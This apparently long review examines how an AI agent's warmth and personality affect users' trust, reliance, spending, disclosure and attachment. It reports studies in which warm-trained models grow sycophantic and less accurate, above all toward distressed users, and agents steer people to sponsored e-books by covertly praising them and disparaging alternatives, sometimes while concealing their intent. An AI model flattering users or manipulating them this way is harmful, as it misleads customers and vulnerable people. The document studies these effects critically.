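Researchers mostly measure what people say about their trust. Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Twelve did not define trust, the other 21 took their definitions from nine different sources, and 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it. Self-reports are a poor substitute for measures of behaviour. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of the task changed how much people relied on an AI without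 a matching change in their reported trust.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting an incorrect answer and underreliance as rejecting a correct one. An agent's warm manner could increase overreliance while reducing underreliance. Whether users benefit would then depend on how often the agent is right.

In this invented example, guests accept 80% of a terse agent's correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones, but 90% and 60% of a warm agent's. Guests who reject an incorrect answer find the right one elsewhere, while those who reject a correct answer end up misinformed. The table shows the share of guests who end up with the right information.

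| How often the agent is right | Terse agent | Warm agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |

With these numbers, warmth helps guests whenever the agent is right more than two-thirds of the time. A study that measured only guests' trust would not show whether warmth had helped or harmed them.

### Ratings of a travel-planning agent

Rahman and Desai had 150 American adults plan a one-day trip to New York with a text-based agent. Using their Trait Modulation Keys, they set all of the agent's Big Five traits to low for one group of 50, medium for another and high for the third. Participants had ten minutes for the task and then rated the agent on six scales. The table gives average ratings, except for likeability, where it gives medians.

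| Rating (scale) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The medium agent scored higher than the low agent on all six ratings, but higher than the high agent only on intelligence and likeability. The high and low agents did not differ significantly on any rating. The medium agent's trust rating was about half a standard deviation above the low agent's, a medium-sized effect.

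Rahman and Desai describe the pattern as an inverted U, with ratings that rise and then fall as the personality gets stronger. But the fall in trust from medium to high personality could be due to chance, so trust may level off instead. Some participants thought the high-personality agent was great, while one compared it to "a teenage cheerleader" and thought its manner made it less credible.

These results show that personality affects what people say about an agent, but they are weaker evidence about warmth because all five traits changed together. The low agent's prompt asked for a disagreeable, disorganised, anxious and reserved agent rather than a neutral one, and people may have rated it lower for any of these traits. Rahman and Desai also collected opinions of the agent without assessing the itineraries, so the experiment cannot show whether the medium agent deserved its extra trust.

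### Matching the agent to the user

Rahman and Desai also examined whether people prefer an agent whose personality resembles their own. Each participant filled in a questionnaire that gave a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. The researchers counted the low, medium and high agents as 1, 3 and 5 on every trait. If *P* is the person's score on a trait and *C* is the agent's, then

alignment = 1 − √(sum of (*P* − *C*)² over the five traits) / √80

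The largest possible gap on one trait is 4, so the squared gaps across the five traits add up to at most 80. The score therefore runs from 0, for a person as different from the agent as possible, to 1, for a perfect match.

Take a user who scores 4 for openness, 4 for conscientiousness, 3 for extraversion, 4 for agreeableness and 3 for emotional stability. The gaps from the high agent are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 11:

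1 − √11 / √80 ≈ 1 − 3.32 / 8.94 ≈ 0.63

The same user has an alignment of 0.81 with the medium agent and 0.34 with the low one.

Participants with higher alignment scores tended to give higher ratings, and the correlation with trust was 0.29. But the medium agent is at the middle of a five-point scale, so nobody can be more than two points away from it. Alignment with the medium agent therefore never falls below 0.5, while alignment with the other two can fall to zero. The median alignment scores were 0.72 for the medium agent, 0.54 for the high one and 0.30 for the low one. A high score may therefore show little more than that the person got the medium agent.

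After Rahman and Desai controlled for which agent each person had used, alignment explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.049). It explained no significant additional variation in the other ratings for which they reported this analysis. Their data therefore do not establish that alignment affects trust, although they call it a "trust slider". Researchers would have to randomly assign people to matching and non-matching agents with equally strong personalities to test that.

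### A trust game with warm and cold partners

In a trust game, participants show trust by risking money. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, ran one with 400 US residents. Each player had ten tokens and chose how many to send to a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner then decided how much to return. If the partner returns a share *s* of the tripled amount, a player who sends *x* tokens finishes with

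10 − *x* + 3*sx*

Sending tokens therefore pays only if the partner returns more than a third of what it receives.

Before playing, participants read a short description of the other player as a human or an AI agent with a skill rating of 1/10 or 10/10. The warm version described a "partner" who "wants what's best for you", and the cold version described an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". The table shows the average number of tokens participants sent.

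| Other player | Warm | Cold | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 6.32 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| Human | 6.31 | 4.85 | 1.46 |

People trusted a warm AI agent as much as a warm human, but trusted a cold AI agent much less than a cold human. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected competence to matter more than warmth for AI agents, but the higher skill rating raised the amount participants risked by only about 0.7 tokens, with no significant difference between AI and human players. The researchers suggest that people particularly fear an AI with goals of its own. The difference between the warmth effects for AI and for humans was barely significant (*p* = 0.04), and each token was worth a penny, so participants risked at most ten pence.

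A more serious limit is that participants read that the other player was warm but never saw it act warmly. A description of a partner as wanting what is best for you is information about the partner's interests, and a sensible player who believes it will send more. The hotel agent's "No trouble at all!" contains no such information. The game measures how much people will risk once they believe that an agent means well, but not whether a friendly manner makes them believe it.

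### Human-like design in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Some chatbots had a human-like design, with a name, a human icon, emojis, informal wording and varying response times. Some had a sociable style, with empathy, warmth and follow-up questions, and others had both or neither.

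On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both features 0.39 points more human-like than the one with neither. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say the increase held across all the countries, but in separate analyses it was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change significantly.

Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, using 100 points they could exchange for money. They sent almost the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect as small as 0.2. They sent more messages to the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25), but that version also wrote more and asked more questions, so the extra messages may not reflect greater interest.

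The game's instructions may have hidden an effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, which is close to the cold description in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's game. An explicit warning about a partner's motives, which hotel guests do not usually get, could easily outweigh four minutes of friendly conversation.

The overall averages may also hide differences between countries. Human-like features increased self-reported trust among Brazilians, who also became more likely to see the AI as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the human-like design without the sociable style. But each country had only about 100 people per version, too few to reliably detect effects much below 0.4. Comparing three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries takes 108 tests, and about five would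 be significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory.

The results of the three experiments are compatible if people trust an agent less when it seems unpleasant or selfish, but trust a charming agent only a little more than a polite one. Rahman and Desai's low agent had an unattractive personality, and Samson and Zaleskiewicz's cold AI was openly self-interested, whereas the plain chatbot in the cross-country study was only factual. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a hotel would lose trust by making its agent rude but gain little by making a polite agent effusive.

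### Does a warm agent deserve more trust?

Some evidence suggests that warm agents are less accurate, which would make extra trust in them misplaced. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

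On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and 11 points when they stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the research, uses the example of the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models reject the myth, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

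The finding about sadness suggests that vulnerable customers could suffer more harm even if they are no more trusting. Suppose Daniel, whose wife has just died, tells the hotel's agent that he is struggling and believes he can cancel free of charge until Friday. If his sadness makes the agent more likely to agree when he is wrong, he gets worse information than a cheerful guest would, and could lose more money even if he relies on the agent no more than that guest does.

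Retraining can damage a model whatever the style of the new text, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The effect on those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, which suggests that warmth was responsible for the warm models' higher error rates.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. Training on the original replies did at least as much damage. On school mathematics problems, for example, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to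 the mismatch between casual conversations and exam-like test questions.

Both teams may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style check only on larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained models with seven or eight billion parameters, which may lose abilities more easily. Even some of Shi and colleagues' results suggest that warmth matters. When the training data was closer to the test tasks, models that were warm about everything scored 7 to 29 points lower on honesty than models that adapted their tone to the topic.

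Prompting a model to be warm has less consistent effects than training it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompting caused similar but smaller losses of accuracy than training. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a warm prompt cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%, but a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages avoided the loss. A small Llama model did better at mathematics with the warm prompt, but its accuracy in medical reasoning fell by half.

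Results for sycophancy also differ between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable characters in 13 models. Agreeableness clearly increased sycophancy in some, but had no effect or the opposite effect in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) links the sycophancy that arises in training to the written criteria an AI judge uses to score a model's replies. Developers can change those criteria, so warmth need not always make a model less honest.

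The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the size of the losses may differ in those models. A hotel testing its own agent should include messages from guests who are distressed or have mistaken beliefs, because neutral questions alone could miss the worst errors.

### Following a warm agent's mistakes

An agent's errors harm customers only if the customers act on them. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each participant saw six answers, three correct and three wrong, from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Participants could look for the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

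Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, even though both chatbots were wrong equally often. This is the most direct evidence here that warmth can raise trust in an agent beyond what its accuracy justifies. However, participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, so they had much less reason to check than a guest who might have to pay for an extra night. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and some always checked while others never did.

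*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for longer tasks. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies and measured how much of it ended up in people's finished work. Both methods measure reliance directly, whereas a questionnaire records only what people say about their trust.

An AI's agreement may mislead users more than its friendly tone does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those with the sycophantic AI felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends. They also trusted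 the AI more and rated its answers more highly.

In the other experiment, Cheng and colleagues had participants read replies about invented conflicts and varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like. Sycophantic replies affected participants' judgement in both styles. Making an agent sound more mechanical may therefore leave much of the problem in place if the agent still tells customers they are right.

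Open flattery can make people wary. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), 224 people used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either kept its position or shifted towards the user's. Shifting reduced trust in the complimentary chatbot but increased trust in the neutral one. A guest who wrongly insists that a £15 change fee does not apply might therefore distrust a complimentary agent that suddenly agrees, but believe a neutral one.

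## Spending, bargaining and giving out personal information

A customer can trust a warm agent without spending more as a result, so the case for concern also requires evidence that this trust changes what people buy, agree to or disclose. Whether such a change is objectionable depends partly on how the agent causes it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuading a customer means offering reasons that she can weigh and reject. Manipulating her means influencing her by bypassing her judgement, for example by exploiting a mood or creating a false impression. Coercing her means leaving her no acceptable alternative.

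Suppose a hotel's agent is selling £40 cancellation cover. If it truthfully explains that the cover refunds guests who cancel before Friday, it is persuading them. If it tells a guest whose wife has just died that it would hate him to lose his money "after the month you've had", it is manipulating him. If it won't release a booking that a guest has already paid for until she buys the cover, it is coercing her.

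Persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart. Hasibur Rahman, who tested the travel-planning agents, asked in Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* (2026) "where the line is between good design and emotional manipulation". An agent that is both friendly and truthful is a hard case. Suppose the hotel makes its best profit on breakfast and has instructed the agent to promote it. The agent cheerfully and truthfully tells a guest that the bread is home-made and that most guests rate the breakfast highly.

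In the hotel's defence, sellers have always praised their goods, and an adult who knows she is talking to the hotel can allow for that, though a young child might not. A critic would reply that the agent's manner suggests it is choosing for the guest. But it would have praised the breakfast just as warmly to a guest who skips breakfast, and it did not mention the cheaper café next door.

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the guest would make the same choice if she knew how the agent was influencing her. If she learns of the instruction and still wants the breakfast, the agent probably persuaded her. But flattery can work on people who recognise it, and people sometimes reject a good purchase because the sales tactic annoys them. The agent's apparent role is a more useful test. Praise from an open salesperson is persuasion, but the same praise is manipulative when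 it comes from an apparently impartial adviser, because the guest will take the adviser's silence about the café to mean that there is nothing better nearby. A friendly personality can create that impression even if the agent says nothing false.

### The e-book experiments

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far an agent can steer people towards products that its operator wants to sell. They asked 2,012 Americans to choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly picked a fifth of the displayed titles at random as "sponsored", so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

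The first experiment compared a search engine that listed sponsored books first, a chat agent that showed them first but described every book neutrally, and a chat agent instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The second tested two more versions of the persuasive agent. In one, participants were warned that the agent would promote some books, and those books had a "Sponsored" label. In the other, the agent was instructed to hide its intent.

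| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

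The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. It is zero for anyone who noticed no bias, and most people scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive agent reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

Conversation alone made little difference, and the gap between search and neutral chat could easily be due to chance. Instructing the agents to persuade added another 34 points. Salvi and colleagues ran the agents on five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

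The agents rarely lied. Outright false claims were only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, while superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common. The agents were also much more likely to add caveats to the other books or to describe them flatly and briefly. Playing down the alternatives in these ways predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise, but the agents praised sponsored books so consistently that the researchers could hardly test the effect of praise. The agents chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these findings are correlations.

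The agent's selective descriptions were like a hotel praising its own breakfast without mentioning a nearby café. Without a warning, participants had good reason to think the agent was simply helping them choose, so the descriptions were manipulative. The warning and label made that objection much weaker, but more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels of the kind used in online shops are insufficient. The result supports this but does not show that labels have no effect. The labelled and unlabelled versions were tested in separate experiments two weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned to see a label. Based on the standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 1. A label that prevented 12 sponsored choices in every hundred would be useful,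 even if it left most of the problem in place. A "Sponsored" label also gives different information from a notice that the agent is a machine.

### Did people want the books they chose?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the agents had truly convinced participants, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

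This reading is too generous to the agents. Around two-thirds of participants gave up a book for a dollar, so most had little attachment to their choice in any version. The test also compares the book with a dollar, when it should compare it with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a reader values one novel at $3 and the agent steers her to another that she values at $2. She keeps the second novel rather than take the dollar, but she is still $1 worse off.

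The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, meaning that roughly one in seven of those who had kept it now gave it up. Most people made the same choice as before, but they could again switch only to the dollar, so anyone who now wanted a different book had no way to show it.

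The experiments are strong evidence that a conversational agent can change what people choose, but Salvi and colleagues did not vary the agent's personality, so the results don't show whether personality matters. A terse agent might have steered people just as well by disparaging the alternatives. The participants were frequent e-book readers, selected by a screening survey that excluded about 65% of respondents, and none spent their own money. Regular readers may have firmer tastes than other shoppers, or they may be more open to suggestions, so the effect on other people could be larger or smaller.

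### Personality and purchases

Studies that do vary an agent's personality have mostly looked at whether it matches the customer's. Shumanov and Johnson (2021), in *Making conversations with chatbots more personalized*, analysed more than 57,000 chatbot interactions. They used machine learning to predict customers' personalities and changed the wording of the chatbot's replies to give it a personality. Customers engaged more with a chatbot whose personality matched theirs. Matching also improved sales in interactions that involved "social gain", which suggests a smaller benefit in routine dealings such as moving a hotel booking.

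*Birds of a feather flock together* reports a similar result from an experiment with a product-recommendation chatbot that was either high or low in extraversion. Extraverted people were more satisfied with the extraverted chatbot and found it friendlier, while introverted people preferred the introverted one. People who were more satisfied with the chatbot and found it friendlier also tended to have a better opinion of the product. However, a better opinion does not necessarily lead to a purchase, and Rahman and Desai found only a weak link between personality matching and trust after controlling for which agent people had used.

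A matching effect is a kind of moderation, but it does not mean that extraverts are more vulnerable than introverts, or the reverse. A company that can detect each customer's type and adapt the agent to it can influence both groups more than it could with a single fixed personality. The average effect of an agent's extraversion could be near zero and hide this, since gains among extraverts would cancel losses among introverts.

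Other evidence gives little reason to expect that a human-like manner generally has large effects on sales. Holger Roschk, a researcher quoted in *Do We Prefer Talking to Humans or Machines in Customer Service* (2025), reports that people often buy, follow advice and return goods at similar rates whether a human or a machine serves them. If replacing the human makes so little difference, small changes to a machine's style, such as adding exclamation marks, may make even less. But averages across many kinds of service could hide larger effects in some of them.

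Spending can also rise for reasons unrelated to trust, so higher sales don't prove that customers trust the seller more. *Service Robots Rising*, by Mende, Scott and colleagues, reports seven experiments in which customers served by a humanoid robot favoured status goods and ordered more food than customers served by a person. The researchers interpret this as compensation for the encounter with the robot. The robots had faces, arms and legs, so the finding may not apply to text-based agents.

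### Giving out personal information

Companies want customers' email addresses and interests as well as their money. In Gnewuch, Yu and Maedche's *The Effect of Perceived Similarity in Dominance on Customer Self-Disclosure to Chatbots* (2020), 205 people used either a dominant chatbot, which made frequent assertions, gave commands and sounded sure of itself, or a submissive one. The chatbot's style and the participants' own dominance together affected how similar they thought the chatbot was to them. People who saw more similarity were more likely to accept the chatbot's advice, which in turn led them to disclose more about themselves.

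People were randomly assigned a chatbot, but how similar they felt to it and whether they took its advice were not randomized. Cooperative people might be more likely to see a likeness, accept advice and answer questions. Some purchases also require disclosure. A guest who accepts the hotel agent's suggestion of an airport transfer has to give her flight number, which need not mean that she has become less cautious. To distinguish disclosure due to rapport from disclosure the purchase requires, researchers would have to count answers to questions that are not needed for the transaction.

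Users also do not necessarily tell the most to the agent they like best. In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, 34 people used an extraverted, an average and an introverted chatbot for four days each. Most preferred the extraverted one but wrote more words to the introverted one. Perhaps a quieter agent leaves the user more to say, but participants did not perceive the introverted chatbot as introverted, so its personality may not be the explanation. The researchers also counted words rather than sensitive details.

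Customers can also give away information without answering any question. In Shumanov and Johnson's work, ordinary messages about a purchase were enough to predict personality. A hotel that used this technique to adapt its agent would hold a psychological profile of a guest who thought she had disclosed only her dates. She could refuse to give her email address, but she could hardly book through the agent without sending it messages. A fraudster, including one who targets older people, could use the same technique just as effectively.

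### Bargaining with an agent

When a customer haggles over a refund, the agent represents the other side. Its warmth could still help the customer if it makes both sides more open about what they want. A negotiation task from Cohen, Zheng and colleagues' *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) shows how. A job candidate and an AI hiring manager negotiate salary and a start date for points. Each extra $5,000 of salary is worth 1,500 points to the candidate and costs the manager 1,500. Moving the start from 1 June to 1 August gives the manager 2,400 points but costs the candidate only 800. If the candidate accepts the later date in return for $5,000 more, both gain:

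candidate: 1,500 − 800 = 700 points

manager: 2,400 − 1,500 = 900 points

The two sides can find this trade only if at least one learns what the other values. But if a candidate tells a warm manager that she hardly cares about the date, the manager may take August and offer nothing in return.

Cohen and colleagues tested this task and a version of it in which one side's gain was always the other's loss. They also tested three situations in which the AI had a motive to hide something. In one of these, a sales agent could earn more by not disclosing that a product was unsuitable. They ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, then repeated the situations with 290 people. The standard agent was high in warmth, expertise, adaptability, transparency and the ability to infer what its partner was thinking. Each of the other agents was low in one of these traits.

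In the simulations, the simulated user's extraversion and agreeableness strongly influenced the results. With real people, the agent's attributes mattered more, above all its transparency, meaning that it sometimes showed the other side its private reasoning. Cohen and colleagues conclude that simulations may miss how sensitive people are to what they can see of an AI.

The samples may explain part of the difference. Half the simulated users were disagreeable, but only 25 of the 290 people were, too few to show much about how agreeableness affects a negotiation. Each combination of situation and agent also had only about 12 people. The result for transparency makes practical sense, since a customer who can read a sales agent's reasons for hiding a fault is in a good position to refuse, though few companies are likely to show customers that reasoning.

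Research on negotiations between people is also inconclusive about whether warmth helps. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (2026), Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which warm communication led to worse financial results when the parties were dividing a fixed sum, and another in which strategic displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and win concessions. They argue that such studies compare only a few broad styles and that people have trouble keeping to one style. For example, a negotiator told to stay friendly may turn cold when the other side is rude.

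Their proposed method, "personality engineering", uses AI agents instead. Researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales, use human ratings to check the result, and test many combinations. One would be a negotiator who is both very warm and very dominant, a combination that theorists often recommend but that is rare among people. Such an agent would sympathise with a customer at length and still refuse the refund. Vaccaro and Curhan caution that the scales may be uneven, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80. Their paper proposes experiments and reports no trial with customers.

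The large-scale results so far come from models bargaining with each other. Vaccaro and Curhan summarise their earlier competition, in which people wrote prompts for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The result for warmth appears to conflict with Kwon and colleagues' simulated disputes, where more agreeable agents scored lower, but an argument over a refund differs from a negotiation in which both sides can gain. People who wrote prompts for warm agents may also have written better prompts.

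Price haggling between models has shown no clear role for personality. In Takenami, Huang and colleagues' *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), AI sellers and buyers with randomly chosen Big Five profiles bargained over second-hand goods. Some sellers had instructions to open with a high price, a tactic that exploits anchoring, the pull of a first number on later judgements. The researchers scored the buyer's result as

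(highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − target price)

A buyer who pays the target price scores 1, and one who pays more than the highest acceptable price scores below zero. When GPT-4o played both buyer and seller, the high opening price cut the buyer's average score from −0.04 to −0.41. Telling the buyer about the tactic raised the score only to −0.35. The buyer's personality did not significantly predict how well the tactic worked. Models that reason at length before answering were less affected by it.

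When customers send an agent to haggle for them, its skill at reasoning may protect them more than its temperament. This evidence cannot show how a person would respond to a charming seller. Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence as mixed on whether people bargain with AI as they do with other people. Of these projects, only the one by Cohen and colleagues had people deal with agents that differed in warmth, and those people were playing assigned roles. It is therefore unknown how much more a customer would pay a warm agent than a cold one.

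### Do customers start to behave like machines?

In a paper in *AI & Society*, Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues (2026) coined the term "robotoid humanness" for a gradual drift in which consumers come to feel most fluent and correct when they fit a machine's logic and pace. As ScienceAlert points out, the paper is entirely theoretical and the team tested nobody. Several news outlets covered it in August 2026, reporting that customer-service AI might be changing customers. The headline of Tangermann's *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (2026) implied that researchers had observed this change.

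The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* proposes a loop in which the agent imitates human behaviour and the customer, who instinctively mirrors a conversation partner, picks up the agent's way of communicating. With repetition, this way of communicating supposedly becomes part of who the customer is.

Even if the theory is right, it may have little bearing on everyday transactions. Inci Toral-Manson, a co-author of the paper, told Nautilus (*Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?*, 2026) that someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day about train times is using a tool. She expects the effect in people who talk to one every night about their day. The team suggests testing whether people's wording becomes clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations, particularly with human-like agents. That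 change alone would not be alarming, because people also write more plainly on tax forms. To support the theory, researchers would have to find the change in how people talk to their friends.

NTU Singapore (2026) reports that customers served by AI were less likely to donate or volunteer afterwards than customers served by people, because they felt less socially connected. The research compared AI with human service, so it doesn't show whether a warmer agent would reduce the effect.

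### What customers gain

Conversational agents also make some purchases easier. A reader can ask an agent for "something like the last one, but less gloomy", while a search engine needs keywords. In the e-book experiments, people who used any of the chat versions were more satisfied than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Satisfaction was higher even when the agent was secretly promoting books, so customer satisfaction does not prove that a company's agent treats customers fairly.

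A researcher writing for the University of Queensland (2026) concludes that a more human-like customer service agent is not always better. For example, Jianna Jin, Jesse Walker and Rebecca Walker Reczek ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business. They found that people buying embarrassing products, such as diarrhoea medicine or acne cream, preferred dealing with a chatbot to dealing with a person, even when shopping alone at home.

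Giving an agent a personality could undermine this benefit. In one of the experiments, PsyPost reports, participants imagined buying a personal lubricant. Those who worried more about how they came across saw a human-like chatbot as more capable of feeling, although they knew it was a machine. A pharmacy that gives its agent a name and a chatty manner may therefore make it less useful to customers who chose it to avoid being judged.

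## Attachment and dependence

An experiment on a single purchase cannot show whether a customer grows fond of an agent over weeks of use. Longer studies can, but their findings are hard to compare because researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" to mean different things.

Attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain the bond between children and their carers, gives the strictest definition of attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four parts of such a bond: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort in distress, drawing confidence from them to explore the world, and feeling distress at separation. According to *Human-AI attachment*, some scholars want research on AI to keep to this definition. For most questions about everyday agents, it is enough to define attachment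 more loosely as an emotional bond with the agent, which may show as distress when the agent is taken away.

The table compares attachment with three other conditions. The example is again Daniel, the recently widowed hotel guest, but here he books his travel through a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

| Term | Meaning | How it might look in Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Repeating an action in a familiar situation with little thought | He asks the assistant about trains every morning |
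| Attachment | An emotional bond with the agent | He feels a loss when an update changes the assistant's manner |
| Dependence | Continued use that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces other things of value | He means to ring his sister in the evenings but keeps talking to the assistant instead |
| Addiction | A disorder in which a person loses control of a behaviour and continues despite serious harm | He talks to it through the night, loses his job as a result and still cannot stop |

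The number of hours Daniel spends with the assistant would not show which of these applies. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in how a person copes with distress. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires on "AI dependence" may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is reliance on a tool to get things done. A busy traveller who would struggle to plan a trip without the assistant could score as dependent without being emotionally attached to it.

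### How an errand becomes company

Some people who become attached to an agent started out with practical tasks. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) includes an interview with a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts who began in 2023 by asking AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By late 2025 she considered herself in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude. She said she had not set out to find a companion and that "it just kind of happened."

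Her case is unusual, but many people use general-purpose systems for company. Before their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support during the previous year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Heavy users of AI were about eleven times as likely as others to have sought company or support from it. Frequent practical use may lead to personal conversation, but the survey cannot establish this, because people who are enthusiastic about AI may use it for everything.

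A general-purpose assistant makes it easy to move from a task to personal conversation because it accepts any topic and the conversation can continue after the task is done. Friendships at work often begin similarly, when one person makes a personal remark during a shared task and the other receives it well. A hotel's own agent offers fewer opportunities for this because a guest has little reason to keep talking after changing a booking.

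*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) found that most use of ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, was neutral or task-oriented rather than emotional, and that signs of dependence were concentrated among the heaviest users.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure a person gets from something, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can separate, as when a gambler feels compelled to play a machine that stopped being fun long ago. Kirk and colleagues tested whether friendly agents produce a mild version of this pattern.

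The researchers used their steering vector to create five versions of one agent, from the most reserved (a dose of −1) to the most relationship-seeking (+1). They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one version, with or without memory of earlier conversations, and to discussing either their emotional lives or UK government policy. Participants talked to the agent for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people used one of the same versions in a single session and answered a further survey about a month later.

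The table shows how much higher the average ratings were for the two relationship-seeking versions than for the two reserved versions in the month-long trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.40 |
| Likeable | 5.44 |
| Helpful | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling that the agent understands | 10.34 |
| Separation distress | 6.04 |
| Reliance | 2.71 |
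| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.83 |
| Seeing the agent as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 |

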